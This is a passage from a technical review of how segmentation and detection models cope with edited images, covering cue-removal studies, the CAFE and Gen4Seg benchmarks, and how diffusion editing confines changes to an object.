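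Style transfer changes both colour and texture, but at different rates. The overall mix of colours changed quickly up to a strength of about 0.3 and little after that. On fully repainted images, AP stayed fairly constant up to that strength and then fell. The models therefore seem to tolerate colour changes better than texture changes. This evidence is indirect, because the colour measure compares how much of each colour an image contains, not where the colours are. Strong repainting also destroys edges inside an object, such as the line between a dog's head and its body, so the change in texture may not explain all of the later drop in AP.

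The models kept more of their AP when the objects' outlines survived, which suggests that they use the outlines. The researchers report that the difference isn't explained by the smaller number of pixels changed when only the objects are repainted, which they tested by using random black and white specks in place of the new style. No model took full advantage of the outline, though. A person can easily pick out a painted dog in an otherwise ordinary photograph, since the change of style marks exactly where the dog is.

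### Which segmentation designs coped best

Most of the models were versions of Mask R-CNN, which adds a mask to each box that Faster R-CNN finds, but the most robust ones used other designs. YOLACT++, which computes a set of masks over the whole image and combines them separately for each object, did best overall. SOLOv2 and SOTR, which predict masks first and derive the boxes from them, did best on medium and large objects.

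None of the three designs crops features to a box before predicting the mask, which may help when a strange texture leads to a badly placed box. But YOLACT++ also uses deformable convolutions, whose sampling points shift to fit the image. These improved robustness in other designs too, so the lead of YOLACT++ may have little to do with how it builds masks.

The scoring may also favour SOLOv2 and SOTR in the overall figures. Both are less accurate than the other designs on small objects in ordinary photographs. The edits reduce accuracy most on small objects, so these two models have less of that accuracy to lose. This can't explain their lead on medium and large objects, which the researchers scored separately.

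Two designs made to handle borders did no better than Mask R-CNN. DETR did worst, though it was designed mainly for detection. Within a given design, deeper backbones usually helped, and Swin, a transformer backbone, was generally more robust than convolutional backbones of similar size. The pre-training method made little difference. Geirhos and colleagues had traced the texture bias of classifiers to ImageNet, but the segmentation models trained without ImageNet also lost accuracy, so COCO or the models' design must contribute.

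### Training on one cue at a time

Editing a test image shows how an existing model reacts to losing a cue, but not how much that cue could have contributed. The model may ignore useful information, or it may fail simply because the image looks unfamiliar. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by training new segmenters on images with some cues removed.

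To isolate colour, they used a network that processes each pixel separately and so cannot learn patterns. To isolate texture, they cut patches from each class, stitched them together and used them to fill randomly shaped cells, so that the outlines gave no clue to the class. For shape, they either reduced the image to a map of its edges or smoothed away the texture while preserving strong edges and colours. They also made grey versions by removing hue and saturation.

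The table shows mIoU in percent on ordinary test images, or on grey versions of them for networks trained on grey images. The convolutional network was DeepLabV3 and the transformer was SegFormer.

| Training images | Cityscapes, convolutional | Cityscapes, transformer | CARLA (simulated streets) | PASCAL Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 65.2 | 66.4 | 75.7 | 45.5 |
| Grey | 64.2 | 64.5 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
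| Texture smoothed away, in colour | 42.2 | 50.5 | 61.5 | 31.3 |
| Texture smoothed away, grey | 27.9 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| Texture patches, in colour | 20.1 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 17.8 |
| Edge map | 13.4 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| Colour of single pixels | 11.3 | – | 15.6 | 4.9 |

When texture was available, removing colour lowered the convolutional network's score on Cityscapes by only one point. Once texture was gone, removing colour lowered the score by another 14 points, and by 24 on the simulated streets. Colour and texture evidently carry some of the same information, so a network can often compensate for losing one but not both. Editing colour alone can therefore fail to show that a model uses colour.

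The scores for shape are misleadingly low because the network was trained only on edge maps but tested on full photographs, which look very different. When the researchers also converted the Cityscapes test photographs to edge maps, its mIoU rose from 13.4 to 55.8. The network trained on smoothed colour images, which had scored higher on full photographs, scored 48.5 on smoothed test images. A network can therefore use edges alone to reach most of the accuracy of one trained on complete photographs.

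Which cue works better also depends on the part of the image. On Cityscapes, the network trained on smoothed colour images correctly labelled 56% of the pixels near borders, compared with 37% for the one trained on texture patches. The texture network did best on large areas such as roads, buildings and vegetation. In the simulator, it even outperformed the other network inside large areas, labelling 90% of the pixels correctly compared with 83%. Mütze and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's small number of distinctive textures, which make texture more informative there than in real streets. Tests in simulators may therefore overstate how much models rely on texture.

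### Removing cues from the test image

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, tested 23 existing segmenters, without retraining them, on similarly edited test images from Cityscapes and ADE20K. One edit smooths away texture while keeping colours and strong edges. The other divides the image into 32 irregular cells and fills each with a random piece of the same image, which breaks up shapes but preserves textures. The table shows mIoU on Cityscapes for five of the models.

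| Model | Original | Smoothed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, convolutional | 0.779 | 0.154 | 0.366 |
| DeepLabV3+, convolutional | 0.802 | 0.179 | 0.346 |
| Mask2Former, convolutional backbone | 0.808 | 0.211 | 0.321 |
| Mask2Former, transformer backbone | 0.835 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| SegFormer, transformer | 0.819 | 0.392 | 0.400 |

In the cleanest comparison, between the two versions of Mask2Former, switching to a transformer backbone nearly doubled the score on smoothed images but only slightly improved the score on the originals. Smoothing keeps the colours, so the models' lower scores on smoothed images must come mostly from the missing texture and fine detail.

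Together, the two studies suggest that models trained on ordinary photographs don't learn to use much of the useful information that remains in smoothed images. A small network trained and tested on smoothed images reached 48.5% mIoU, about three quarters of what the same design achieved with complete photographs. DeepLabV3+, a larger model trained on ordinary photographs, kept only 22% of its score when tested on smoothed images. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the amount of smoothing may differ too.

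Heinert and colleagues also calculate a shape bias for each model. Let *Q*ₛ be its score on smoothed images and *Q*ₜ its score on shuffled ones, and let *s* and *t* be the averages of these scores over all the models tested. The shape bias is

(*Q*ₛ / *s*) / (*Q*ₛ / *s* + *Q*ₜ / *t*).

The paper interprets a shape-bias value above 0.5 as favouring shape over texture, but such a value only means that a model leans more towards shape than the average model in the test. On ADE20K, PSPNet scored 0.188 on smoothed images and 0.119 on shuffled ones, yet its shape bias of 0.447 would class it as texture-biased. Adding or removing models from the test would also change the other models' values.

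Performance on the smoothed images can help predict how well a model resists noise, blur and other corruptions. The rank correlations between the two were 0.76 on Cityscapes and 0.85 on ADE20K, compared with 0.53 and 0.26 for shuffled images. Accuracy on the original images also correlated with robustness, at 0.50 and 0.72, so part of the relationship may be due to some models being better overall.

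### Surfaces that suggest the wrong object

The paintings in Stylized COCO don't suggest any particular class. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, instead made edits that point to a specific wrong answer. They tested promptable segmenters, which take a short phrase and mask whatever it describes. Each of the 2,146 samples in their benchmark, CAFE, includes an edited image, the target's original mask, a correct prompt and a misleading one. The edits are of three kinds:

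- Surface pattern (1,111 samples). A suitcase gets a giraffe's markings. "Suitcase" is correct and "giraffe" is misleading.
- Context (593 samples). A teddy bear sits in a snowy landscape. "Teddy bear" is correct and "polar bear" is misleading.
- Material (442 samples). An aeroplane consists of cloud. "Cloud" is correct and "real airplane" is misleading.

Image generators often spoil such edits, so human reviewers kept only 4.4% of the 48,423 generated images. The table shows how often each system accepted the misleading prompt.

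| System | Surface pattern | Context | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1% | 4.7% | 63.3% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| SAM 3 with checks by GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% |

Every system failed most often on material edits, but this doesn't mean that material affects segmenters more than surface pattern does, because the correct answer differs between the two tests. A giraffe-patterned suitcase still counts as a suitcase, but the benchmark no longer counts an aeroplane made of cloud as an aeroplane. A model that recognized objects only by their outline would pass the pattern test by accepting "suitcase" and rejecting "giraffe", but would fail the material test by accepting "real airplane".

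SAM 3 and OpenSeeD come fairly close to that pattern. A classifier with a strong texture bias would instead mistake the suitcase for a giraffe. So at least these two models seem to rely more on an object's outline than on its surface when the surface is misleading.

The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the material errors. Many people would call a crystal figure of a dove "a dove", and the misleading prompt is wrong only because it specifies a "living dove". A segmenter that gives little weight to words such as "living" or "real" would accept the prompt even if it detected the change of material. In 37.8% of the material samples, however, SAM 3 accepted the misleading prompt on the target and also failed to segment the target with the correct prompt.

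When GPT-5.5, a language model that can examine images, checked SAM 3's masks, errors on material fell by more than half, but errors on context rose from 7.9% to 12.0%.

An accepted prompt doesn't prove that the edit caused the error. Grounded SAM 2 accepted at least 90% of the misleading prompts in every category, so it may accept almost any prompt when there is a clear object to mask. Prompting it for a giraffe in the original photograph of the suitcase would show how much of its error rate is unrelated to the giraffe's markings. Liang and colleagues also edited only one target per image, so CAFE doesn't test whether a model can distinguish a painted suitcase from an ordinary one beside it.

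### Searching for appearances that fool a detector

A detector may handle most changes to an object's surface but fail on a few. In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2020) searched for such failures in the detector YOLOv3, two years after their study of removed cars and sidewalks. They trained a network to represent the layout of an object's parts separately from the appearance of each part. To edit an object, they erased it with an inpainter, redrew it with the same layout but a different appearance, and pasted it back.

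Left unrestricted, the search would find meaningless images that confuse the detector. The researchers therefore built each new appearance from real objects of the same class. If *V*₁ to *V*ₙ describe how a certain part looks in *n* real cows, the new cow's part has the appearance

*V* = α₁*V*₁ + … + α*ₙVₙ*,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Each part has its own weights, so a new cow can have a head like one cow's and a body like another's. In ten steps, the search adjusts the weights to increase the detector's error.

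A search that changed the appearance of one object per image lowered a detector's mAP from 81.2 to 62.4. When the search could also move and resize the object, mAP fell to 59.5, so appearance accounted for most of the drop. The starting score was unusually high because the images came from COCO's training set. The same detector scored 46.1 on COCO's test images.

People still recognized most of the edited objects. At least two of three judges agreed that the object belonged to its original class in 93% of cases, compared with 99% for real objects. They also rated the edited objects as less typical, usually 2 or 3 out of 5, while most real ones got 4 or 5. The detector also did worse on less typical real objects in ordinary photographs. It was right about more than 70% of those rated 5, but only 35% to 40% of those rated between 1 and 3.

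Some of the failures seem to involve colour. A cow was detected as a "horse" after its colour changed, and a person as a "dog" after a small shift in hue. A dog that turned white near some sheep was detected as a "sheep", which suggests that its new colour and its surroundings together caused the error. Other objects, including a frisbee and a fire hydrant, took on the colours of the background and went undetected. The search could change colour and texture freely, and in these examples it could also change position, so none of them isolates the effect of colour.

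The results also lack a control in which the network redraws each object with its original appearance. Three examples do include this step, and in them the detector's confidence stayed the same or rose, from 0.89 to 0.91 for a bird and from 0.82 to 0.93 for a dog. This is reassuring, but three examples are too few to determine how much of the 19-point drop comes from redrawing alone.

Shetty and colleagues also report that editing one object lowered the detector's confidence in 59% of the untouched objects in the same image, counting any decrease, however small. Small random shifts up or down would lower about half the scores, so 59% is weak evidence that changing one object's appearance affects the detection of others.

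### What happens when only the colour changes?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from a study of driving scenes, but it consists of a few pictures. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) kept a vehicle's pixels unchanged and used a diffusion model to repaint its surroundings, steering the model towards scenes that would make a detector fail. The detector failed on about 6.6% of the generated images. The researchers then changed the colour of the car in one of these failures to red and to blue, and the detector still failed.

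This fits Zarei and colleagues' explanation that the surroundings caused the failure. It doesn't show that detectors are insensitive to colour, because the test began with a detection that was already wrong. To test whether colour matters, they would have had to recolour cars that the detector had found.

Tests on greyscale images give more systematic evidence that models often don't need colour. The four classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues tested recognized objects about as well in grey as in colour, although the test images were clear pictures on white backgrounds that all four had already classified correctly. The segmenters trained on grey images also did nearly as well as those trained on colour images.

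A grey fire hydrant provides no evidence from hue, while a green one among bushes provides misleading evidence and is also harder to separate from its background. The segmenters trained on greyscale images could not learn that hydrants are usually red or yellow, so we can infer little from their results about how a model trained in colour would respond to a green one.

A tester can change an object's colour without changing its texture by altering the hue of each pixel and keeping its brightness, which preserves the pattern of light and dark. This method needs no image generator and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* uses a generator and scores colour and material edits separately on the same segmenters.

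## Applying appearance and geometry edits to the same segmentation models

Studies of recoloured objects and studies of moved objects mostly use different models, images and scores, so comparing their results doesn't show which kind of edit does more harm. A direct comparison has to apply both kinds to the same models. Wildandyawan and Nishi tried this on a small scale in 2020 with their three classifiers of digits. They distinguished relations that treat the image as a whole (a blurred 4 is still a 4) from relations that treat it as an object with a structure (a 4 with a longer stem is still a 4).

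The test images for the whole-image relations combined ten printed digits with three levels each of horizontal blur, vertical blur, noise, shearing, rotation and erosion, giving 10 × 3⁶ = 7,290 images. On average, the classifiers misread 23% of these, compared with 39% of the images with lengthened strokes.

That difference doesn't mean that structural changes are harder to handle, because the whole-image set weights every digit equally and the lengthened set does not. The number of lengthened images, 3,906, matches three lengths at each end of each stroke, so a three-stroke digit yields 3⁶ = 729 images and a one-stroke digit only 9. Five digits (1, 3, 4, 5 and 7) supply 3,645 of the 3,906 images, so trouble with lengthened 7s would raise the rate considerably.

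Wildandyawan and Nishi then pooled the two sets into a "composite" test and counted 89% more misread images than with the whole-image set alone. Pooling only adds images, so the count could hardly have fallen. No image received both kinds of edit, so the test doesn't show how the edits interact.

### Thirteen segmenters and six kinds of edit

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* compares how appearance and geometry edits to real photographs affect 13 semantic segmentation models. Its editing program, Gen4Seg, changes an object's colour, material, size or position, or the weather or artistic style of the whole picture. Gen4Seg grew out of the same group's earlier paper, *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which edited only appearance.

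Gen4Seg reuses the existing labels after an appearance edit and moves or shrinks them with the object after a geometry edit. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan) points out that results from simulated worlds may not carry over to the real one. Gen4Seg avoids this problem by starting from real photographs.

The researchers built two editable-attributes (EA) benchmarks. Pascal-EA comes from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes, and COCO-EA comes from COCO-Stuff, which labels 80 object classes and 91 background classes. For the appearance edits, they kept only photographs whose largest object fills more than 20% of the image. Pascal-EA has 805 images across its appearance sets and 848 across its geometry sets, and COCO-EA has 2,879 and 3,034.

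They summarize each model's robustness with a score called mR:

mR = (average mIoU over the edited sets) / (mIoU on the reference images).

For example, the transformer model Mask2Former scored 87.5 on the Pascal-EA reference images. It scored 85.4 after colour edits, 61.5 after material edits, 85.3 after weather edits and 79.1 after style edits, an average of 77.8. Its mR for appearance is therefore 77.8 / 87.5 = 0.89.

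A ratio like this can rank models differently from their plain scores. When an object in COCO-EA moved by the larger of two distances, the open-vocabulary model SEEM scored 24.9 and the older convolutional model DeepLabV3+ scored 20.8. But SEEM has the lower mR for geometry, 0.90 against 0.94, because its score was higher before the edits. A developer choosing a model would usually prefer SEEM, while a researcher studying what models depend on would look at the ratio.

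### What lies behind the averages

Averaged over the 13 models, mR on Pascal-EA is 0.89 for appearance edits and 0.96 for geometry edits. On COCO-EA, it is 0.87 and 0.91, respectively. These figures suggest that segmenters handle moved and shrunken objects better than changed surfaces, but each figure averages over quite different edits. Dividing the average score for each edit by its reference score shows the effect of each edit separately.

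| Edit | mIoU kept, Pascal-EA | mIoU kept, COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 97% | 96% |
| Material | 72% | 89% |
| Weather | 96% | 85% |
| Style | 92% | 81% |
| Size 0.2 | 98% | 92% |
| Size 0.4 | 96% | 85% |
| Position 0.2 | 97% | 95% |
| Position 0.4 | 95% | 92% |

On Pascal-EA, material edits cause most of the gap between appearance and geometry edits. The models kept an average of 95% of their mIoU under the other three appearance edits, close to the 97% they kept under the geometry edits.

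On COCO-EA, the gap between appearance and geometry edits comes from weather and style, which alter every pixel. Without those two, geometry edits would have been slightly more harmful than appearance edits, since the models kept an average of 91% of their original performance under geometry edits and 92% under colour and material edits, which change only a single object's surface. Shrinking an object to the 0.4 level reduced performance more than changing its material did.

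Shrinking an object did more harm than moving it on COCO-EA, as it had in the earlier tests of detectors on COCO photographs.

### Two different ways of scoring

The scores for shrinking and material edits are less directly comparable than they appear in the table. After an appearance edit, the researchers score the whole image. After a geometry edit, they score only the edited object and ignore the background. As a result, the reference scores on Pascal-EA are 83.2 for appearance and 72.8 for geometry, and those on COCO-EA are 43.9 and 23.6.

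Scoring the whole image dilutes the effect of a material edit on COCO-EA, because the 91 background classes are unedited but make up more than half of the average. If every class started with the same score and the background classes lost nothing, a loss of 11% over all 171 classes would mean a loss of about 23% on the 80 object classes. This rough estimate is well above the 15% that models lost on shrunken objects at the 0.4 level, and not far from the 28% they lost to material edits on Pascal-EA. Material edits may therefore do more harm than moderate shrinking in both benchmarks.

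The background classes could also explain why the geometry reference score on COCO-EA is so low. If the average still includes these classes even though background pixels are not counted, most of them would score zero and roughly halve the mean. This would lower the scores both before and after the edit, so it would have little effect on the ratio.

The reference images also differ. Appearance edits are compared with copies of the photographs that the editor has processed with an unchanged description. Geometry edits are compared with the original photographs, so any harm from pasting the object and repainting the gap counts as an effect of the object's new size or position. This makes the geometry edits look more harmful than they are.

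Scoring only the object also hides any effect on the rest of the scene. Suppose an editor moves a bus to the right and a segmenter labels it perfectly but still labels the empty road where it used to be as "bus". The error falls outside the scored area, so it doesn't lower the model's score. The score would also miss a model confusing road with sidewalk after a car has moved, an error like the one Shetty, Schiele and Fritz found after removing cars. Gen4Seg doesn't insert or remove objects, so its geometry results cover only part of what object-level edits can change.

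### How much shrinking is too much

Larger size values in Gen4Seg mean a greater reduction, although the paper's main text states the opposite. All 13 models did worse at 0.4 than at 0.2 on both benchmarks, and the supplement describes 0.6 and 0.8 as "more extreme reductions". The supplement reports results at these two levels for five of the models: DeepLabV3+, Segmenter, Mask2Former, OVSeg and SEEM. The table shows the average share of mIoU that these five kept at each level.

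| Size value | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 49% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 49% |

At 0.6, shrinking lowered performance far more than material edits did in either benchmark. Whether segmenters seem less sensitive to geometry than to appearance therefore depends on how far the researchers took the geometry edits. Appearance edits have no natural limit either. Yin and colleagues used a setting that controls how strongly the new description affects the image. On objects turned to wood, five models kept 74% of their mIoU at the weakest setting and 63% at the strongest. Nobody has established how strong a wood edit must be to match a given amount of shrinking.

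Shrinking an object also lowers IoU even if the model's boundary error stays the same in pixels. Suppose a segmenter misses a strip 2 pixels wide around the edge of a square object. If the object is 200 pixels across, the IoU is (196/200)² = 0.96. If the editor shrinks it to 120 pixels and the model misses the same strip, the IoU falls to (116/120)² = 0.93, and at 40 pixels it is 0.81. This effect could account for much of the small drop on Pascal-EA up to 0.4, but not for the collapse after that.

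PASCAL VOC mostly contains photographs of a single large object, so models trained on it may have seen few small objects. This would explain why their performance fell further than that of the COCO models at 0.6 and 0.8, but not why they did better up to 0.4.

### Is material really the hardest appearance edit?

Changing an object's material harms performance more than changing its colour on both Pascal-EA and COCO-EA. The researchers conclude that all models are more vulnerable to material changes than to any other appearance edit, but this is true of all 13 models only on Pascal-EA and of none on COCO-EA. On COCO-EA, every model scored lower on style than on material, and 11 of the 13 also scored lower on weather than on material.

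Scoring the whole image probably explains some of this difference, since a new style affects the background classes and a new material doesn't. The effect of a style edit also varies widely with the style. In the 2024 study, the 11 models kept 92% of their mIoU on images turned into paintings but only 34% on sketches, which have neither colour nor texture. Whether style ranks above or below material therefore depends on how many sketches the style set contains.

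Material edits may also seem to harm segmentation more than they do, because they can change what the object is. Gen4Seg uses a language model to rewrite a description of the photograph, then passes the new description to the image editor. The instruction for material gives "a wooden cat sculpture" as an example of how to rewrite "a cat", and one result was "a wooden airplane model on the ground". The label remains "cat" or "aeroplane". A segmenter therefore loses points for leaving the sculpture or the model airplane unlabelled, although many people would defend that decision and the CAFE benchmark would count it as correct for a prompt such as "real airplane".

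The wording can't explain the whole effect. The 2024 instructions specified "a wooden airplane" rather than a model of one, yet the models kept only 74% of their mIoU averaged over four materials, close to the 72% in the later study. They kept 64% with paper and between 77% and 78% with wood, stone and metal. In the two models for which Yin and colleagues report results by class, edits in general reduced performance more on cats, dogs and horses than on buses and trains. One possible explanation is that a wooden horse is less clearly a horse than a wooden bus is a bus, but the editor may also have had more difficulty with living things.

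Both studies attribute the effect of material to texture bias, but one of the 2024 results fits this explanation poorly. Covering objects in dots or stripes also changes their texture, yet the models kept 90% and 91% of their mIoU, about as much as when the researchers painted the objects violet or pink. Texture bias should have caused a larger drop. The explanation could still be right if the models rely on finer detail, such as the grain of fur, and the patterns left that detail visible. Or the models may be reacting to something else that a new material changes, such as shading and reflections.

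The small effect of colour depends on which colours are used. The 2024 study used deliberately unusual colours, and models kept 89% of their mIoU with violet, 90% with pink and 86% with several colours at once. In the later study, the colours came from a language model and included ordinary choices such as a white and blue train, and models kept 97% of their mIoU. The later study also used a different editing program and some different segmenters, so the colours may not explain the whole difference.

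### Convolutional, transformer and open-vocabulary models

Of the 13 models, four are based on convolutional networks, four are based on transformers and five are open-vocabulary models. The table shows the average mR for each group.

| Models | Appearance, Pascal-EA | Appearance, COCO-EA | Geometry, Pascal-EA | Geometry, COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
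| Transformer | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Open-vocabulary | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The newer groups handled appearance edits much better but had almost no advantage on geometry edits. On Pascal-EA, this could be because the geometry edits were too mild to reveal differences between the models. COCO-EA is more informative, because the models lost 8% to 9% there and the convolutional group did marginally best. Stronger shrinking doesn't produce a consistent ranking either. Over the 0.6 and 0.8 levels, DeepLabV3+ had the lowest mR of five models on Pascal-EA (0.30) and the highest on COCO-EA (0.62).

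The transformer models' advantage with appearance edits can't be attributed to the transformer architecture itself. The researchers point out that transformer models also tend to be larger and to have more pre-training. Three of the four convolutional models use ResNet-50, a fairly small backbone.

Four models offer a somewhat cleaner comparison because they all use the same type and size of transformer backbone, Swin-B. When an object's material changed on Pascal-EA, MaskFormer and Mask2Former, which learn a fixed list of classes, kept 69% and 70% of their mIoU. OVSeg and CATSeg, which are open-vocabulary models, kept 85% and 83%. Backbone type can't explain this difference. The obvious candidate is CLIP, which both open-vocabulary models use and which was trained to match images with captions. People writing captions online often call a wooden cat a cat, so CLIP may have learned to match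 wooden cats with the word "cat".

However, the benchmark may favour these models because the researchers used CLIP to discard edited images that didn't match their new descriptions. The wooden cats that remain are the ones CLIP could recognize as wooden cats.

Yin and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2024, reporting that transformer models were more accurate than convolutional ones but not necessarily more robust. Mask2Former kept only 73% of its mIoU over all the edits in that study, the smallest share of any model. In the later study, it kept 89% on Pascal-EA, more than any convolutional model.

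The sketches in the 2024 study only partly explain this reversal, because the order also changed for colour alone. Mask2Former kept 86% of its score on recoloured objects in the 2024 study, compared with 89% for DeepLabV3+. In the later study it kept 98%, compared with 97% for the DeepLab model. (The later paper lists that model as DeepLabV3 in its appearance results and DeepLabV3+ in its geometry results.) Mask2Former seems to have been particularly sensitive to unusual colours, or to images from the older editor. A ranking from one benchmark is weak evidence about architectures in general if a different choice of colours can change the order of two models.

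### Training with altered images

Four common ways of altering training images were also tested to see whether they make Mask2Former more robust. CutOut blanks out random squares. CutMix replaces a rectangle with part of another image and changes the labels to match. AugMix blends several copies of an image that have been altered by rotations, shifts and colour changes. A method by Hendrycks and Dietterich adds blur, fog and noise. The table shows mIoU on Pascal-EA, with mR in the last two columns.

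| Training | Reference | Colour | Material | Weather | Style | mR, appearance | mR, geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.5 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 85.3 | 79.1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| CutOut | 89.6 | 84.2 | 48.5 | 85.2 | 75.7 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| CutMix | 90.6 | 86.4 | 52.4 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Blur, fog and noise | 91.2 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 86.2 | 80.1 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| AugMix | 91.6 | 85.5 | 56.8 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

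None of the four methods raised mR for appearance. AugMix lowered this ratio mostly because it improved the score on the reference images. Its average score on the edited images was 77.5, almost the same as the 77.8 with standard training. It slightly raised the scores for colour, weather and style, and lowered only the score for material. CutOut and CutMix, by contrast, lowered the average score on edited images, mainly through large losses on material.

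The 2024 study tested the same four methods with the same model, but found that CutMix raised the score for all nine edits to an object's colour, material or pattern, with an average gain of 2 points over the four materials. In the later study, CutMix lowered the material score by 9 points, and the paper doesn't explain the reversal. Both studies give a single score for each method, without repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much scores vary by chance. The claim that none of these methods helps with appearance therefore needs another test.

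The gain from CutMix on geometry is more convincing. It raised the scores at both sizes and both positions by 2.4 to 4.1 points, while the reference score rose by less than half a point. The researchers suggest that CutMix helps because its training images contain partial and displaced objects. Those images also contain many pasted borders, and the moved objects in Pascal-EA are pasted too, so CutMix may have made Mask2Former more robust to pasting rather than to unusual sizes and positions. Testing this would require pasting each object back in its original place.

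Gen4Seg can also produce training images. Training Mask2Former on equal numbers of real and edited images raised its reference score on PASCAL VOC from 87.5 to 91.8, only 0.2 points more than training with AugMix did. Half of the edited images had appearance edits and half had geometry edits. The reference score measures accuracy only on ordinary images, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at segmenting wooden or shrunken objects.

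Another experiment did test robustness, but only to weather. The researchers trained two segmenters on Cityscapes street scenes with generated fog, rain, snow and darkness, then tested them on real photographs of these conditions. Average mIoU rose from 41.5 to 46.7 for HRNet and from 47.0 to 51.0 for SegFormer, but their scores on ordinary Cityscapes images fell by more than 4 points. ISSA, an existing method that mixes the styles of different images, did better on the bad-weather photographs and barely changed scores on the ordinary ones.

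### Two edits in one image

Gen4Seg can apply two edits to the same image, which Wildandyawan and Nishi's composite test did not do. Average mIoU was around 80 after a colour edit, around 70 after a size edit, and about 60 after both. Gen4Seg concludes that two changes are harder for models than one, which is unsurprising. It would be more interesting to know whether the two changes together lower mIoU more than their separate effects would predict.

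The published figures hint that colour and size edits interact. Colour edits alone left 97% of the score, and size edits alone left between 96% and 98%. If the effects were independent, both together would leave about 93% to 95%. From the geometry reference score of 73, that would be at least 67, well above the 60 reported for the combined edits. A model might rely more on colour when an object is too small for its texture to be visible. But the comparison uses rounded figures and assumes that the researchers scored the combined images in the same way as the size edits. Two rounds of editing also leave more traces in an image than one, which could account for the extra loss.

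### What exists for detectors

No equivalent benchmark for object detectors seems to exist. The studies closest to Gen4Seg each overlap with it only in part. *ImageNet-E* (2023) changes an object's size, position and direction, as well as the background, but it tests image classifiers and does not edit the object's surface. Malik and colleagues tested detectors but edited only the background. The Gen4Seg researchers plan to extend their work to instance segmentation.

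The closest thing to a direct comparison is Shetty, Fritz and Schiele's search for failures of YOLOv3, in which appearance changes accounted for most of the drop in mAP. This resembles the pattern on Pascal-EA, but the search targeted the most damaging edits. The small further drop from moving and resizing objects therefore measures the extra damage found when the search could also change size and position, not how much a detector's mAP falls when an object simply moves.

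## Telling model weaknesses from editing artefacts

When a segmenter mislabels a bus that was edited to look wooden, the cause may be the wood or something else the editor changed. A developer needs to know which, because only a real weakness will recur on ordinary photographs. The table lists common side effects of editing and how each could affect a detection or a mask.

| Side effect | How it arises | Possible effect on the output |
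|---|---|---|
| Pasted edges | A cut-out lacks the slight blur that joins real objects to a scene | The hard outline makes the object easier to find, or unlike anything in the training data |
| Lighting | An inserted object is too bright or casts no shadow | The object stands out more than a real one, which raises confidence |
| Resolution | Shrinking or enlarging an object resamples its pixels | Fine texture disappears, and the label may change with it |
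| Compression | The program saves the image again, or encodes and rebuilds it | Small objects anywhere in the image fall below the confidence threshold |
| Fill texture | The area behind a removed object is too smooth or repetitive | The detector reports an object in the gap, or the segmenter labels road as wall |
| Neighbouring pixels | The new colour or texture spills past the object's outline | A nearby object changes its label, which looks like an effect of context |

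Simple pasting produces hard edges and wrong lighting but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A generative editor blends edges better but may change pixels anywhere. Artefacts can hide a weakness, for example when a hard edge helps a detector find a moved object it would otherwise miss.

### How Gen4Seg confines an edit

Gen4Seg makes its appearance edits with a diffusion model, which is trained to predict the random noise added to images. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a written description.

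To edit a photograph, Gen4Seg runs this process backwards to find a noise pattern from which the model can approximately recreate the photograph. It then removes the noise twice, in 50 steps each, once with the original description, such as "a red bus on the road", and once with the new one, "a green bus on the road". For part of the process, it copies internal features from the first run into the second, which preserves the layout. A module called ControlNet also feeds the segmentation labels to the model so that the green bus keeps the outline of the red one.

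When an edit turns a bus green, the pavement can still turn greenish. A diffusion model links words to parts of the picture through cross-attention, which gives every position a weight for every word. These weights locate objects only roughly, so "green" has some influence beyond the bus. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* counters this leakage with an energy term and a restoring step.

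The energy term measures how much of the attention inside the object's mask *M* goes to the edited words. If *s*(*p*) is their share of the attention at position *p*, and the mask covers |*M*| positions, then

*L* = (1 − (1/|*M*|) Σ *s*(*p*))²,

where the sum runs over the positions inside the mask. If the edited words receive 40% of the attention there, *L* is 0.6² = 0.36. The program adjusts the partly denoised image to lower *L* and repeats this until *L* is no higher than 0.2, which corresponds to a share of about 55%.

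This formula, as printed, counts only attention inside the mask. It strengthens the edit on the bus but doesn't directly penalize "green" on the pavement. The restoring step deals with the pavement. After each denoising step, the program replaces everything outside the mask with the same area from the unedited run:

*z′* ← *M* · *z′* + (1 − *M*) · *z*,

where *z′* is the edited run, *z* is the unedited one, and *M* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside.

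The replacement takes place in the model's compressed version of the image, so the pavement still differs slightly from the photograph after the model rebuilds the picture. In 2024, Yin and colleagues decided against making a similar replacement at every step because it caused many artefacts along object borders, and they restricted the attention maps instead. The later version brings the replacement back alongside the energy term, but its own filter still flags object borders among the faulty areas.

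### What the comparison with other editors measures

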